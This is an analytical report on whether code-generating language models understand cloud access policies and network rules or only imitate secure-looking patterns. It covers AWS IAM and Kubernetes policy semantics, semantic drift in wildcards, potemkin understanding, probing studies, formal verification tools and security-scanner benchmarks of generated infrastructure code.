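# Testing whether code-generating models understand security rules or imitate patterns

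## Access policies, network rules and what understanding them means

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in text files that software uses to create them. For example, a team using Terraform, a common tool, can write a template that declares a storage bucket and the rules on who may read it. Because these files are text, language models can write them, and models now write access policies, firewall rules and whole cloud configurations. With the worst mistakes, the file still loads and the provider enforces it as written, so the fault comes to light when somebody reads data that nobody meant to share. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, point to exposures of customer data at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB, where the cloud systems correctly followed configurations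 that didn't match what the administrators intended.

A model might produce a file of security rules by working out what each rule permits, or by imitating the look of secure files in its training data. To tell which it did, a tester first needs an exact account of what a rule means. The rules at issue are access policies, which govern who may do what to which resource, and network rules, which govern which machines may connect to which others.

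### How AWS decides on a request

Acme, an invented company, wants its developers to read the files under acme/project-data/, and only from the company network. In the policy language of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, the rule could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DevelopersReadProjectData",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/developers" },
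    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme/project-data/*",
    "Condition": { "IpAddress": { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24" } }
  }]
}
```

The block inside the square brackets is a statement, and a policy may hold many. Five of its fields settle the decision. The *principal* is whoever asks, in this case anyone acting in the developers role. The *effect* is either Allow or Deny. The *action* names an operation: S3 is AWS's storage service, which keeps files as objects in buckets, and GetObject reads one object. The *resource* is the target, identified by its Amazon Resource Name, which here ends in the bucket acme and a path. The *condition*, which is optional, restricts the circumstances; this one requires an address between 203.0.113.0 and 203.0.113.255. The Sid is only a label. A policy attached to a bucket, like this one, must name its principal, while AWS's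 *Grammar of the IAM JSON policy language* forbids the field in a policy attached to a user or a role, where the principal is already clear. (IAM is Identity and Access Management, the AWS service that handles permissions.)

The asterisk at the end of the resource is a wildcard that matches any run of characters, and a question mark matches any single character. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, the asterisk in a resource name also matches slashes, which it normally doesn't do on a command line. A pattern ending in `/*/test/*` therefore matches both 1/test/object.jpg and 1/2/test/3/object.jpg.

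When a statement contains several condition operators, all of them must hold, as AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values* specifies. A request may also lack the value that a condition tests. The section on condition operators in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the example of the source address, which is missing when a request arrives through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from a customer's own network inside AWS. The comparison then fails and the Allow above grants nothing. An Acme developer working on a machine inside Acme's private cloud network could therefore be refused, whatever Acme meant by "the company network". With a negated operator, however, a missing value makes the condition true.

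AWS denies requests by default, except those from the account's root user. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes two kinds of denial. A request is implicitly denied if no statement allows it, and explicitly denied if a Deny statement matches it, which overrides every Allow. The document's example policy allows all permission-management actions that begin with Get or List and denies all that end in Report. GetOrganizationsAccessReport fits both patterns, so AWS denies it. AWS would still deny it if a second policy explicitly allowed the reports.

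Deny's precedence over Allow matters when more than one policy applies to a request. Acme could drop the condition from its Allow and add a Deny on the same reads from every address outside 203.0.113.0/24. On its own, the new version admits the same requests as the old one. But if someone attaches another policy that lets developers read the bucket from anywhere, a developer at home gets in under the old version and not under the new one, because the Deny still applies. According to AWS (2025), its enforcement code looks for a matching Deny in every policy that applies to the request, including those an organisation sets for all its accounts. Vatsa and colleagues model one policy at a time, which is the natural unit for testing a model, but a finding about a single policy does not show what an account permits.

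Deny statements can also contain a double negative. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician allows everyone to read every object, then uses a field named NotResource to deny everyone access to every object *except* the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. Only those files are public, even though the policy begins by allowing access to everything.

Variables in a policy, which AWS fills in when a request arrives, can create a way around a prohibition that looks complete. Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026), in *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*, describe a policy for connected devices that allows each device to subscribe to a message channel bearing its own name and forbids any device to connect under the name "private". In the messaging protocol, a # at the end of a channel name matches everything below that point.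 A device that connects under the name # can therefore subscribe to /#, which includes /private.

### How network rules decide on a connection

A network rule matches connections by source, destination, protocol and port, the number that identifies a service on the receiving machine (22 for SSH remote login, for instance). Rules usually give addresses in blocks, written in CIDR notation, such as 203.0.113.0/24. The number after the slash is how many leading bits an address must share with the one written. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so /24 leaves eight bits free and the block covers 256 addresses. A smaller number means a larger block, so 203.0.113.1/32 is a single address and 0.0.0.0/0 is the entire IPv4 internet.

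In many firewalls, the order of the rules determines which one applies. AWS's *Network ACL rules*, which covers the filters around a section of a cloud network, explains that evaluation starts at the lowest-numbered rule and the first match applies even if a later rule contradicts it. Cisco's *Access control rule order* describes the same procedure for a commercial firewall, except for rules that only monitor traffic. Suppose rule 100 allows SSH from 10.0.0.0/8 and rule 110 denies SSH from 10.0.5.0/24, the guest network. Guests can connect because rule 100 matches first. If the two numbers were swapped, guests would be blocked. In an AWS access policy, the Deny would apply in either position, so someone who follows the conventions of one language when writing in the other can produce rules that look sensible but do the wrong thing.

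Security groups, AWS's filters around individual machines, have no deny rules. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a new group lets no traffic in and all traffic out, and when several groups apply to one machine, AWS pools their rules. Adding a group can therefore let more traffic into a machine, but it can't block traffic that another group allows. An administrator who wants to admit everyone except the guest network has to list the address ranges that cover everyone else.

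Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, has the opposite default. Its basic workload is the pod, and a NetworkPolicy restricts traffic to and from the pods it selects. *Network Policies*, in the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36, explains that a pod accepts all inbound connections until a policy for inbound traffic selects it. The pod then accepts only what the applicable policies list, plus traffic from the machine on which it runs. No policy can block what another allows. A policy that selects every pod and lists no inbound rules closes a whole namespace (a named division of the system) to inbound traffic. If the same policy lists one empty rule, it opens the namespace to all inbound traffic, and no further policy can close it again. The same rules apply separately to outbound traffic, and a connection between two pods must be allowed at both ends.

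One punctuation mark can change who gets in. Here is the core of a rule on inbound traffic, adapted from the Kubernetes documentation:

```yaml
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        team: developers
    podSelector:
      matchLabels:
        role: reporting
```

This admits pods labelled "reporting" in namespaces labelled "developers". With a dash in front of podSelector, the list has two entries instead of one:

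```yaml
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        team: developers
  - podSelector:
      matchLabels:
        role: reporting
```

The rule now admits every pod in any developers namespace, and also the reporting pods in the policy's own namespace. Both versions are valid, but either may have no effect, because a separate network plugin enforces the policy. If the plugin doesn't support the feature, Kubernetes still accepts the policy and traffic flows as before.

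### A policy as a function

For all their differences, these languages do one job: they assign a decision to every possible request. Vatsa and colleagues write a request as a tuple (δ, a, r, e) of principal, action, resource and environment, the last covering facts such as the source address. Let Q be the set of all such tuples. A statement is then a partial function on Q: it returns Allow or Deny for the requests it matches and nothing for the rest. A policy P is a set of statements ρ, and the requests it allows are

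**Allow(P) = { q ∈ Q : ∃ρ ∈ P with ρ(q) = Allow, and ∄ρ′ ∈ P with ρ′(q) = Deny }**

The formula includes both default denial and the precedence of Deny. A request that no statement matches fails the first clause, and a request that any Deny statement matches fails the second. The policy is therefore a total function, with P(q) = allow when q belongs to Allow(P) and P(q) = deny otherwise. A first-match firewall needs a different formula, because the lowest-numbered rule that matches q determines the decision, but the result is still a function from requests to decisions. Two policies are semantically equivalent when they allow the same set of requests, even if their text differs. Q is far too large to list, but a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can often compare two such sets without listing them.

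The same method works for other clouds. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, treats each wildcard in a Microsoft Azure role as the set of operations it matches, then subtracts the operations the role excludes. If a role grants `Microsoft.AAD/*` but excludes reads and deletes, five operations remain. Microsoft's catalogue held 15,481 operations when Parisel retrieved it in June 2025. As Microsoft adds operations, an unchanged wildcard can come to allow more of them.

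With the formula in hand, it is easy to say what goes wrong in a second version of Acme's policy, identical to the first except for one line:

```json
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme/project-*"
```

This example is adapted from one that Vatsa and colleagues use to illustrate what they call semantic drift. The company network and the payroll folder below are additions. A model asked to let developers read project files might write `project-*` when the intended scope was `project-data/*`. Because the asterisk also matches slashes, the shorter pattern matches every object in the bucket whose path begins with "project-".

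| A developer asks to read | From | Intended policy | Drifted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| acme/project-data/build.log | 203.0.113.40 | allow | allow |
| acme/project-data/build.log | 198.51.100.1 | deny | deny |
| acme/marketing/plan.pdf | 203.0.113.40 | deny | deny |
| acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv | 203.0.113.40 | deny | **allow** |
| acme/project-data.zip | 203.0.113.40 | deny | **allow** |

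The drifted policy allows everything the intended one does, so developers would notice nothing, and a tester who tried only the reads that should succeed would pass both versions. Both also deny the obviously prohibited requests, those from the wrong network or for an unrelated folder. Only a request that the drifted policy allows and the intended one denies can reveal the difference. Vatsa and colleagues give a second example of this kind, in which a mention of "S3 buckets for logs and backups" turns into access to any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name.

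### Validity and correct meaning

Both versions of Acme's policy are syntactically valid, meaning the parser accepts them. IAM finds JSON syntax errors when someone creates or edits a policy, according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference*, and a companion tool, IAM Access Analyzer, runs further checks and makes recommendations. Neither the grammar nor the syntax check includes information about where Acme keeps its payroll.

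AWS's documentation includes valid policies that grant more or less access than intended. In a policy attached to a user or role, AWS completes a truncated resource name with wildcards, so `arn:aws:sqs` covers every message queue in every region and account. A sample policy that AWS labels as not working is meant to let a user launch three families of virtual machine, but it doesn't let the user launch any. Its condition checks the machine type, and AWS also applies that condition to the disk images, key pairs and other resources involved in a launch, which have no machine type to compare.

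Judging whether a policy is correct requires a statement of what it should allow. Vatsa and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for using models to write policies. Existing tools can compile a complete and unambiguous statement without a model, but an ambiguous one gives no reliable standard for checking the model's output. This is a stronger objection to using models than to testing them. A tester can reasonably write complete specifications for a few hundred cases, because the aim is to see what the model does with them.

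### A working definition of understanding

In this report, a model understands a security rule to the extent that its answers change when the rule's meaning changes, stay the same when only its text changes, and agree across different tasks about the same rule.

Suppose the model is asked whether a developer on the company network may read acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv. It should answer no under the intended policy and yes under the drifted one. For acme/project-data/build.log, it should answer yes under both. Let M(P, q) be the model's answer about request q under policy P. The first requirement is that M(P, q) and M(P′, q) differ wherever P(q) and P′(q) differ. A model could meet this requirement while getting both answers wrong, so a tester also needs an independent source of right answers, called an oracle in software testing.

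The second requirement is that M(P, q) = M(P′, q) for every q whenever P and P′ are equivalent. This can be tested with many harmless changes. AWS notes that the order of elements in a statement makes no difference, and a single action can be written with or without square brackets. Changing a label is a sharper test. Renaming the drifted statement "ProjectDataOnly" changes no decisions, so a model that then begins to call the policy safe is relying on the label.

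Meeting only one of these requirements is weak evidence of understanding. A model that calls every configuration insecure will give the same verdict however the text changes, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit will catch every change of meaning.

For the third requirement, the tasks might be explaining a policy in words, deciding single requests, writing the policy from a description, or finding the fault in a mutant, which is a copy with one deliberate fault. Suppose a model describes the drifted policy as giving access to project data only, then correctly answers that a developer can read the payroll file. Its description and its decision imply different allowed sets, so at least one of them is wrong. Vatsa and colleagues build an experiment on this idea, in which a model explains a policy and then rebuilds it in a fresh context from the explanation alone. They expect a model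 that understands the policy to produce an equivalent one. A model can still be consistently wrong, for example if it always treats the asterisk as stopping at a slash, so its answers also need to be checked against the oracle.

This definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not address whether a model has any inner experience of grasping a rule, and it does not require a particular internal mechanism. A correct policy evaluator written in a few thousand lines of conventional code would meet the definition for every request it can process. Understanding in this sense also comes in degrees, since a model may handle path wildcards well and missing condition values badly.

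People do not reliably meet the standard either. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change was 39% without their summarising tool and 93% with it. So a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model only imitates secure code. Errors that change when a policy is reworded but still allows and denies the same requests are much stronger evidence.

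## Three views of what the models are doing

There are three ways to view a code-generating model that writes `project-*` where Acme meant `project-data/*`. On the imitation view, the model may have reproduced a familiar pattern without working out what it matches. On the partial competence view, it may interpret patterns correctly but have had no way to know that a payroll folder is next to the project data. On the verification view, the cause may matter less than the absence of a check that would have caught the error. These views overlap, and Vatsa and colleagues give arguments for both imitation and verification.

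### Imitation

On the imitation view, a model writes security rules the way it writes any other text, by continuing with what usually comes next in its training data. More generally, on this view, a model trained only on the form of a language reproduces statistical patterns in the text, and anything that looks more sophisticated is a result of scale. Jin and Rinard (2023) trace the general view to a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller and argue against it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

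*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that models trained on large open-source collections learn insecure practices along with secure ones, and that the resulting flaws often appear in programs that otherwise work. For cloud configurations, the argument that models imitate patterns also relies on the claim that published examples tend to be permissive, because a tutorial has to work in every reader's account. That is plausible, but supporting it requires measuring how permissive the published templates are, and the paper's point is about code in general.

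If habits from training are strong, a better example in the prompt should do little to change them. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, compared models given patched code with models given vulnerable code. The patched examples didn't reduce how often models reproduced flaws, which the study attributes to entrenched learned behaviour. But it also found that models mostly didn't copy a flaw from a single example. If they rarely copy flaws, a patched example has little to improve, so the comparison is weak support for imitation.

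A better argument is that a line turning on encryption or blocking public access to a bucket is the same at Acme as anywhere else, so a model can learn it as part of what a careful template looks like. Such lines don't determine whether developers should be able to read the payroll folder, because the right pattern depends on Acme's folder names and intentions.

Models seem to have an internal marker for secure-looking code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activations of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, that separates secure from insecure code in the paper's examples. Activations for words in a secure function align with this direction, while those for words in an insecure function point away from it. According to the paper, vulnerabilities are often confined to a small piece of code, as when a C program calls `gets`, which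 reads input of any length, instead of `fgets`, which takes a limit. A marker of this kind suits flaws that sit in a single word. The pattern `project-*`, by contrast, is harmless in a bucket with no payroll folder, so the flaw can't be identified from the pattern alone.

Vatsa and colleagues also propose an "informal-to-formal asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to describe a formal object in ordinary language than to produce one from a description. A model can describe a policy by matching structures it saw in training, but to write one it must choose particular characters, and it may not track what each of them permits. They use the asymmetry to explain why models' explanations were better than the rebuilt policies in their round-trip experiment.

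Part of this asymmetry comes from the task itself. "Developers can read project files from the company network" fairly describes both the intended and the drifted policy because it doesn't specify whether the payroll folder is included, which an actual policy must do. Human administrators also find it easier to describe a policy than to write one. The asymmetry therefore supports imitation only if models fall short even when the description must be precise enough to decide every request.

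### Tests made for people

A job candidate who explains that Deny overrides Allow and works through one example correctly will probably get the next example right too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies this inference about people and whether it holds for models.

Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and f₀ is the correct one. People hold only a small set of interpretations, F_h, because they misunderstand things in structured ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S ⊆ X for which

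f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f₀(x) for all x ∈ S ⟹ f = f₀.

An exam built on a keystone is therefore a sound test for people, even though it covers a tiny fraction of X. Mancoridis and colleagues show that the same exam is valid for models if their set of possible interpretations, F_l, equals the human set, F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h. If models can misread a concept in ways that no person does, they can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages.

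Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time when generating a new example of it and 40% of the time when editing one. For classifying examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, so a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong. Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, improved later performance only modestly.

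They also had each model judge examples it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04 but still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so consistent answers can't replace an oracle.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts comes from security. The comparison with people also rests on little evidence. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that people might fail the same tasks by giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But people do make surprising mistakes with access policies. In the user study by Vatsa and colleagues, most participants working without the summarising tool failed one sub-task, which was to compare two policies that were worded differently but allowed exactly the same requests. These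 participants had moderate experience of AWS permissions. Knowing the general rule is thus a poor keystone for policies even among people. A tester of models also has to check for errors that no examiner of people would think of, such as trusting a statement's label over its contents.

### Partial competence

On the partial-competence view, a model does work out what rules mean, but goes wrong when it lacks something the decision depends on. Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026) make this case for network rules in *NetInspector*. They asked models whether a new rule would conflict with the policies already in force, and attribute the missed conflicts to poor access to facts about the network, not to weak logic.

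Suppose a standing policy blocks the dormitories and a new rule lets one particular machine through. The two conflict if the machine is in the dormitories, but neither rule specifies where it is. Zhang and colleagues write the test as Conflict(P_new, P_i; σ), where P_new is the new rule, P_i is a standing policy and σ is the state of the network (its layout, its groups and the capacity of its links). Without σ, even a perfect reasoner couldn't determine whether the rules conflict. A model that answers "no conflict" is wrong because it has failed to notice that this information is missing.

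This argument is less clear when the facts are in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models lack structured internal representations of network layout, and models that received the raw network state still made many errors. If a model can't follow a group hierarchy spelled out in its prompt, the problem is hard to distinguish from poor reasoning. The view differs most from the other two when it predicts that adding a short, relevant fact will correct the answer.

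Ambiguous requests can produce errors of the same kind. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into policies in Cedar, a language in which forbid rules override permit rules. One of the requirements reads "The producer may also download any track." This could give the producer a separate right to download or restrict the band's right to a member who is also the producer. "Also" favours the separate right, so a model that chose the restriction would have misread the English without misunderstanding any access rule.

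In other cases it is hard to say which of the two went wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give a requirement that limits payments by finance managers to business hours and to approved invoices "unless the request comes from the corporate network". If a model writes the network exception as a separate rule, a manager on that network can issue payments at midnight. Zhou and colleagues count this as a violation because they read the exception as lifting only the approval requirement, but a reader could also take "unless" to cover both restrictions. Asking the model in plain words whether the midnight payment is allowed would help to separate the causes. If it answers that the payment is forbidden but writes a policy that allows it, it understood the sentence and made the error when writing the policy.

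Zhou and colleagues also argue that unfamiliar syntax can hide competence. They fine-tuned two open models on verified Cedar policies and concluded that the training works largely by "letting models express authorization logic they already have". Their explanation fits Qwen3.8-27B reasonably well. Before fine-tuning, 80% of its policies were valid Cedar, and 36% of the valid ones were correct. Afterwards, nearly all were valid, and 47% of those were correct. The explanation fits the smaller Qwen3.5-9B badly, because the share of its valid policies that were correct rose from 6% to 43%. Zhou and colleagues caution that the valid policies a model writes before fine-tuning are a selected group, but a rise that large looks more like the model learning authorization logic than learning to express logic it already had.

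Syntax errors also don't explain the failures of the strongest models tested. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in 98% and 100% of 375 scenarios, respectively, but only 34% and 31% of their policies passed every check on what the policy allowed. The average policy from either model passed more than 70% of its checks. This pattern is consistent with partial competence, although the models never saw the checks, and some checks may enforce choices that the written requirement left open.

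### Program meaning inside the models

If a model computes what a rule means, that computation should leave some trace inside it. Researchers look for such traces in the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. They use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from those numbers.

Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language that moves a robot around a grid. Five pairs of grids preceded each program and showed the world before and after the program ran. The training text never contained the states in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's hidden states as it wrote, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The best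 probe scored an average of 82.3% across the three.

A probe could reach that score even if the hidden states held only a list of the commands written so far, because it could learn to work out the commands' effects itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by keeping the programs and hidden states but changing what the commands meant, so that `turnRight`, for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to predict the resulting robot states from the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new probes should have been as accurate as the original ones. Instead, accuracy on the robot's current state fell by between 1.7 and 12.4 points, depending on the probe and on how much the meanings had changed. The hidden states therefore held something closer to the commands' real meaning than a list, though where the drop was smallest, the probe may still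 have worked out much of the robot's state itself.

The experiment shows that a model trained only on text can learn to represent what programs do, but this result applies only partly to access policies. Every training program was correct and came with examples of its behaviour, whereas published policies seldom come with lists of the requests they allow and deny. The Karel programs also had no branches or loops, so each command changed the robot's state once, in the order of the text. A policy has no running state to follow, and a Deny in its last statement can override an Allow in its first. A closer experiment would give a model a policy and a request, probe for the decision, and use an altered language in which Allow overrides Deny as the control.

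Evidence from larger code models is mixed. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Troshin and Chirkova found that code models represented syntax and variable names well, but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing. This last property matters most for comparing policies, although models have changed a great deal since 2022. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), Yu, Mangal and colleagues distinguished vulnerable from secure code more accurately using models' internal representations than with standard prompting. This suggests that models can contain security information that their answers don't reflect.

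Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found a signal of correctness before the model had written any code. On 444 programming tasks, a probe on Qwen3-4B predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct, with a score of 0.881 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. The probe may be picking up how hard the task looks, which requires no grasp of the program. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) makes the more general point that the model's later steps may be unable to use information that a probe can extract. For policies, a probe could at most show that the relevant information is present, and the tester would still have to check whether the model's answers follow that information.

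### Verification and its paradox

On the verification view, whether someone can check the policy a model writes matters more than what goes on inside the model. A solver gives the same result for a policy whether its author understood it, copied it or guessed. Vatsa and colleagues conclude that language models should help people read the results of formal analysis, but should not be the source of truth about what a policy permits.

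They base this on a dilemma about specifications, which they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If a specification is complete, the model is unnecessary, and if it is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's output against. They argue that in either case nobody can rely on a model to synthesise correct policies.

Their own software is a counterexample to the claim that a complete specification makes a model unnecessary. The tool, PolicySummarizer, computes an exact regular expression (a formula for a set of strings) that covers every resource a policy allows. It then has a language model write a shorter expression and counts how many strings the two have in common, up to a fixed length. For the musician's policy with the double negative, the exact expression ran to more than 4,000 characters, and the model's one-line version matched it perfectly. The specification was complete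 and the tool could check the output, but the model still contributed a result that people can read, which the exact method could not. A model could similarly help a team that wants to shorten a tangled policy without changing what it allows.

One reply to the other half of the dilemma is that partial properties are worth verifying. A company may be unable to list everything a policy should allow and still be certain that the public should have no access. If U is the set of requests from the public, the property is Allow(P) ∩ U = ∅, and a solver can test it without any other information about what the company wants. Vatsa and colleagues mention an extension of Zelkova, the solver that AWS uses on policies, that verifies whether a policy blocks public access. But this check would miss the drift at Acme, because the intended and drifted policies both admit only developers and so both pass.

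In *Can You Check That?*, Masood and Nofal (2026) give a general definition of such partial checks. Let P(x, y) mean that y is a correct output for input x, and let s be whatever is known about the network. An intrinsic check is a test Q for which P(x, y) ⟹ Q(x, y, s). Every correct output passes, so any output that fails is wrong, but incorrect outputs can pass too. One of their checks requires every address and location in a generated rule to appear in the request.

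How reliable a pass is depends on the false-accept rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. With seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Masood and Nofal measured rates of 0% for detecting contradictions between network requirements, 5.6% for translating requirements into rules, and up to 30% for summarising log entries. Errors such as semantic drift can pass. For example, if the request is to let developers read project files, `project-*` can pass because it introduces no name that the request lacks.

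AutoCedar goes further and turns an ambiguous specification into a checkable one. Vatsa and Eiers, two of the three researchers behind the paradox, also worked on it. Before the model writes a policy, the system builds a floor F, the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling C, the set of all requests it may allow. The final policy has to satisfy F ⊆ Allow(P) ⊆ C, so it can either allow or deny requests that are in C but not in F. To build these sets, the system proposes small pieces of meaning, each tied to a sentence in the requirements, and a reviewer approves or rejects them. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks. On 200 cases with independent reference policies, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

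The paradox still holds in a weaker form. As Vatsa, Shome and colleagues acknowledge, the floors that AutoCedar computes can be joined into a valid policy that passes all its checks. For those targets, as for complete specifications, the last step needs no model. The model is useful earlier, when it proposes what each sentence means, but the solver cannot detect errors made at that stage. For example, if the reviewer approves a vocabulary in which "band member" is a general role, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the mistake. AutoCedar also allows a second language model to take the reviewer's place, in which case the target itself depends on how well models understand the requirements. Verification reduces the understanding needed to write the policy, but someone still has to understand the intention well enough to say what counts as correct.

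### What each view predicts

The imitation and partial competence views differ most in their predictions when the prompt contains every fact needed for a decision. A competent model should then succeed however the policy is worded, while an imitator's success should still depend on the wording. The verification view's predictions are about what a checker adds, because the view makes no claim about the model's inner workings.

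| Test | Imitation | Partial competence | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical pairs, one secure and one not | The model gives both the same verdict when both look equally careful | The model tells them apart if the prompt contains the facts that separate them | The model's verdict is unreliable, but a solver can find a request that separates the pair |
| Rewrites that keep the meaning | Verdicts shift with labels, order and unfamiliar phrasing | Verdicts mostly stay the same | A solver confirms equivalence whatever the model says |
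| Agreement across tasks | Good descriptions sit beside wrong decisions and faulty rebuilt policies | Answers agree, and a misreading in one task recurs in the others | Disagreement does little harm if someone checks the final policy |
| Added facts, such as group membership | Little improvement, unless the added wording resembles the answer | Marked improvement on the cases that depend on the fact, and little elsewhere | Improvement is dependable when the fact enters the specification or the checker |

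## What security scanners show about generated configurations

Several studies of generated configurations use a simpler measure than any of these tests. They run a security scanner, a program that searches files for insecure settings on a fixed list, and count the matches, called findings. A file with no findings does not by itself show that the model understood security rules, because the model may have reproduced a familiar safe template, or the file may contain almost nothing that the scanner can check.

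### How a scanner rule works

Checkov, an open-source scanner, has a rule numbered CKV_AWS_70 against storage buckets that anyone can use. Its core fits in a few lines:

```text
for each bucket policy in the file:
    for each statement whose effect is Allow:
        if the principal is "*", or a list that includes "*":
            report a failure
if no statement failed, report a pass
```

An asterisk in the principal field means everyone, so a match often indicates a real exposure. But the rule doesn't evaluate which requests the policy allows. It skips Deny statements, so it would fail the musician's policy described earlier, even though a Deny statement in that policy restricts the public Allow.

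Both versions of Acme's policy pass because both name the developers role as the principal, and the rule doesn't check the resource field, where `project-data/*` became `project-*`. Rules that do check that field generally look for an asterisk on its own, which neither version has. A stricter rule that flagged any wildcard not directly after a slash would catch the drifted policy, but it would also flag buckets where the same pattern is harmless. Acme could instead write its own rule requiring every path that developers can read to begin with `acme/project-data/`, which would work because it encodes Acme's intention.

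### Counting findings

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) tests whether models write less secure configurations than people do. Its benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 descriptions of deployment tasks. Shaw gave these to 12 model setups, ranging from small open models such as Phi-3 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some models tested at more than one reasoning setting. Shaw then ran the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

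Larger files tended to have fewer findings per resource. In the human templates, the average fell from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. In the generated files, the Spearman correlation between size and findings per resource was −0.55, where −1 would mean that every larger file had a lower rate. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size, and every model configuration had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource and 1.4 for the largest files, where the difference was not statistically significant.

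Much of this gap may come from the prompts rather than from misunderstanding. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts ask for something insecure, such as a server with an open SSH port. If a model opens the port as asked, the scanner still reports a finding. An early version of the paper described the prompts as specifying function only, and Shaw corrected it after an outside researcher, Lokesh Chauhan, audited the released data. With the insecure prompts removed, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. But only 15 prompts leave security entirely to the model and so would show its own habits. On such prompts the ratio was 4.01 by Shaw's classification and 2.50 by Chauhan's, too wide a spread to support a firm conclusion.

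The figure for single-resource files may also be distorted because Shaw's parser undercounts resources in Kubernetes files and in CloudFormation, AWS's own template format. It finds only about one resource in the average generated file in these formats, so many of them probably land in the single-resource group, with all their findings attributed to one resource. The human templates are also an imperfect control because they were not written for these tasks and many are curated examples.

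Weak models can look safest by raw counts of findings. Phi-3 had the fewest findings in Shaw's study because it declared almost no resources that the parser could recognise, but it had the most findings per resource of any model. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect using Checkov alone. The study gave 458 tasks to eleven models and allowed each model up to five attempts per task if a validator reported errors. The resulting files typically failed between 5 and 15 Checkov rules each. CodeLlama, a small, older model, had the fewest failures at 2,227, and GPT-5 mini had the most at 3,925. Models that declared more kinds of resource gave Checkov more to check, and Checkov can't assess a file it can't parse. About 70% of the failures were informational or of low severity, and none was critical.

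Shaw's data on reasoning bear more directly on imitation. If a model had to work out what each setting permits, extra reasoning should help. On the simpler tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had 13% fewer findings per resource with extended thinking than without it. The thinking runs also used a more random sampling setting, so the reduction may not be due to reasoning alone. The model also reasoned very little, using a median of 29 tokens (word fragments) on a simple task, compared with 886 for a typical answer. One of Shaw's explanations is that the model treats configuration as something to recall. That fits the imitation view, although experienced engineers also write routine templates without much thought.

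### Valid, correct and secure

Terraform has two built-in checks. `terraform validate` checks that a file is well formed, with its required fields and references in place. `terraform plan` works out what Terraform would create, which exposes problems such as missing values. Neither command flags a database that is open to the internet, because that is a valid setting.

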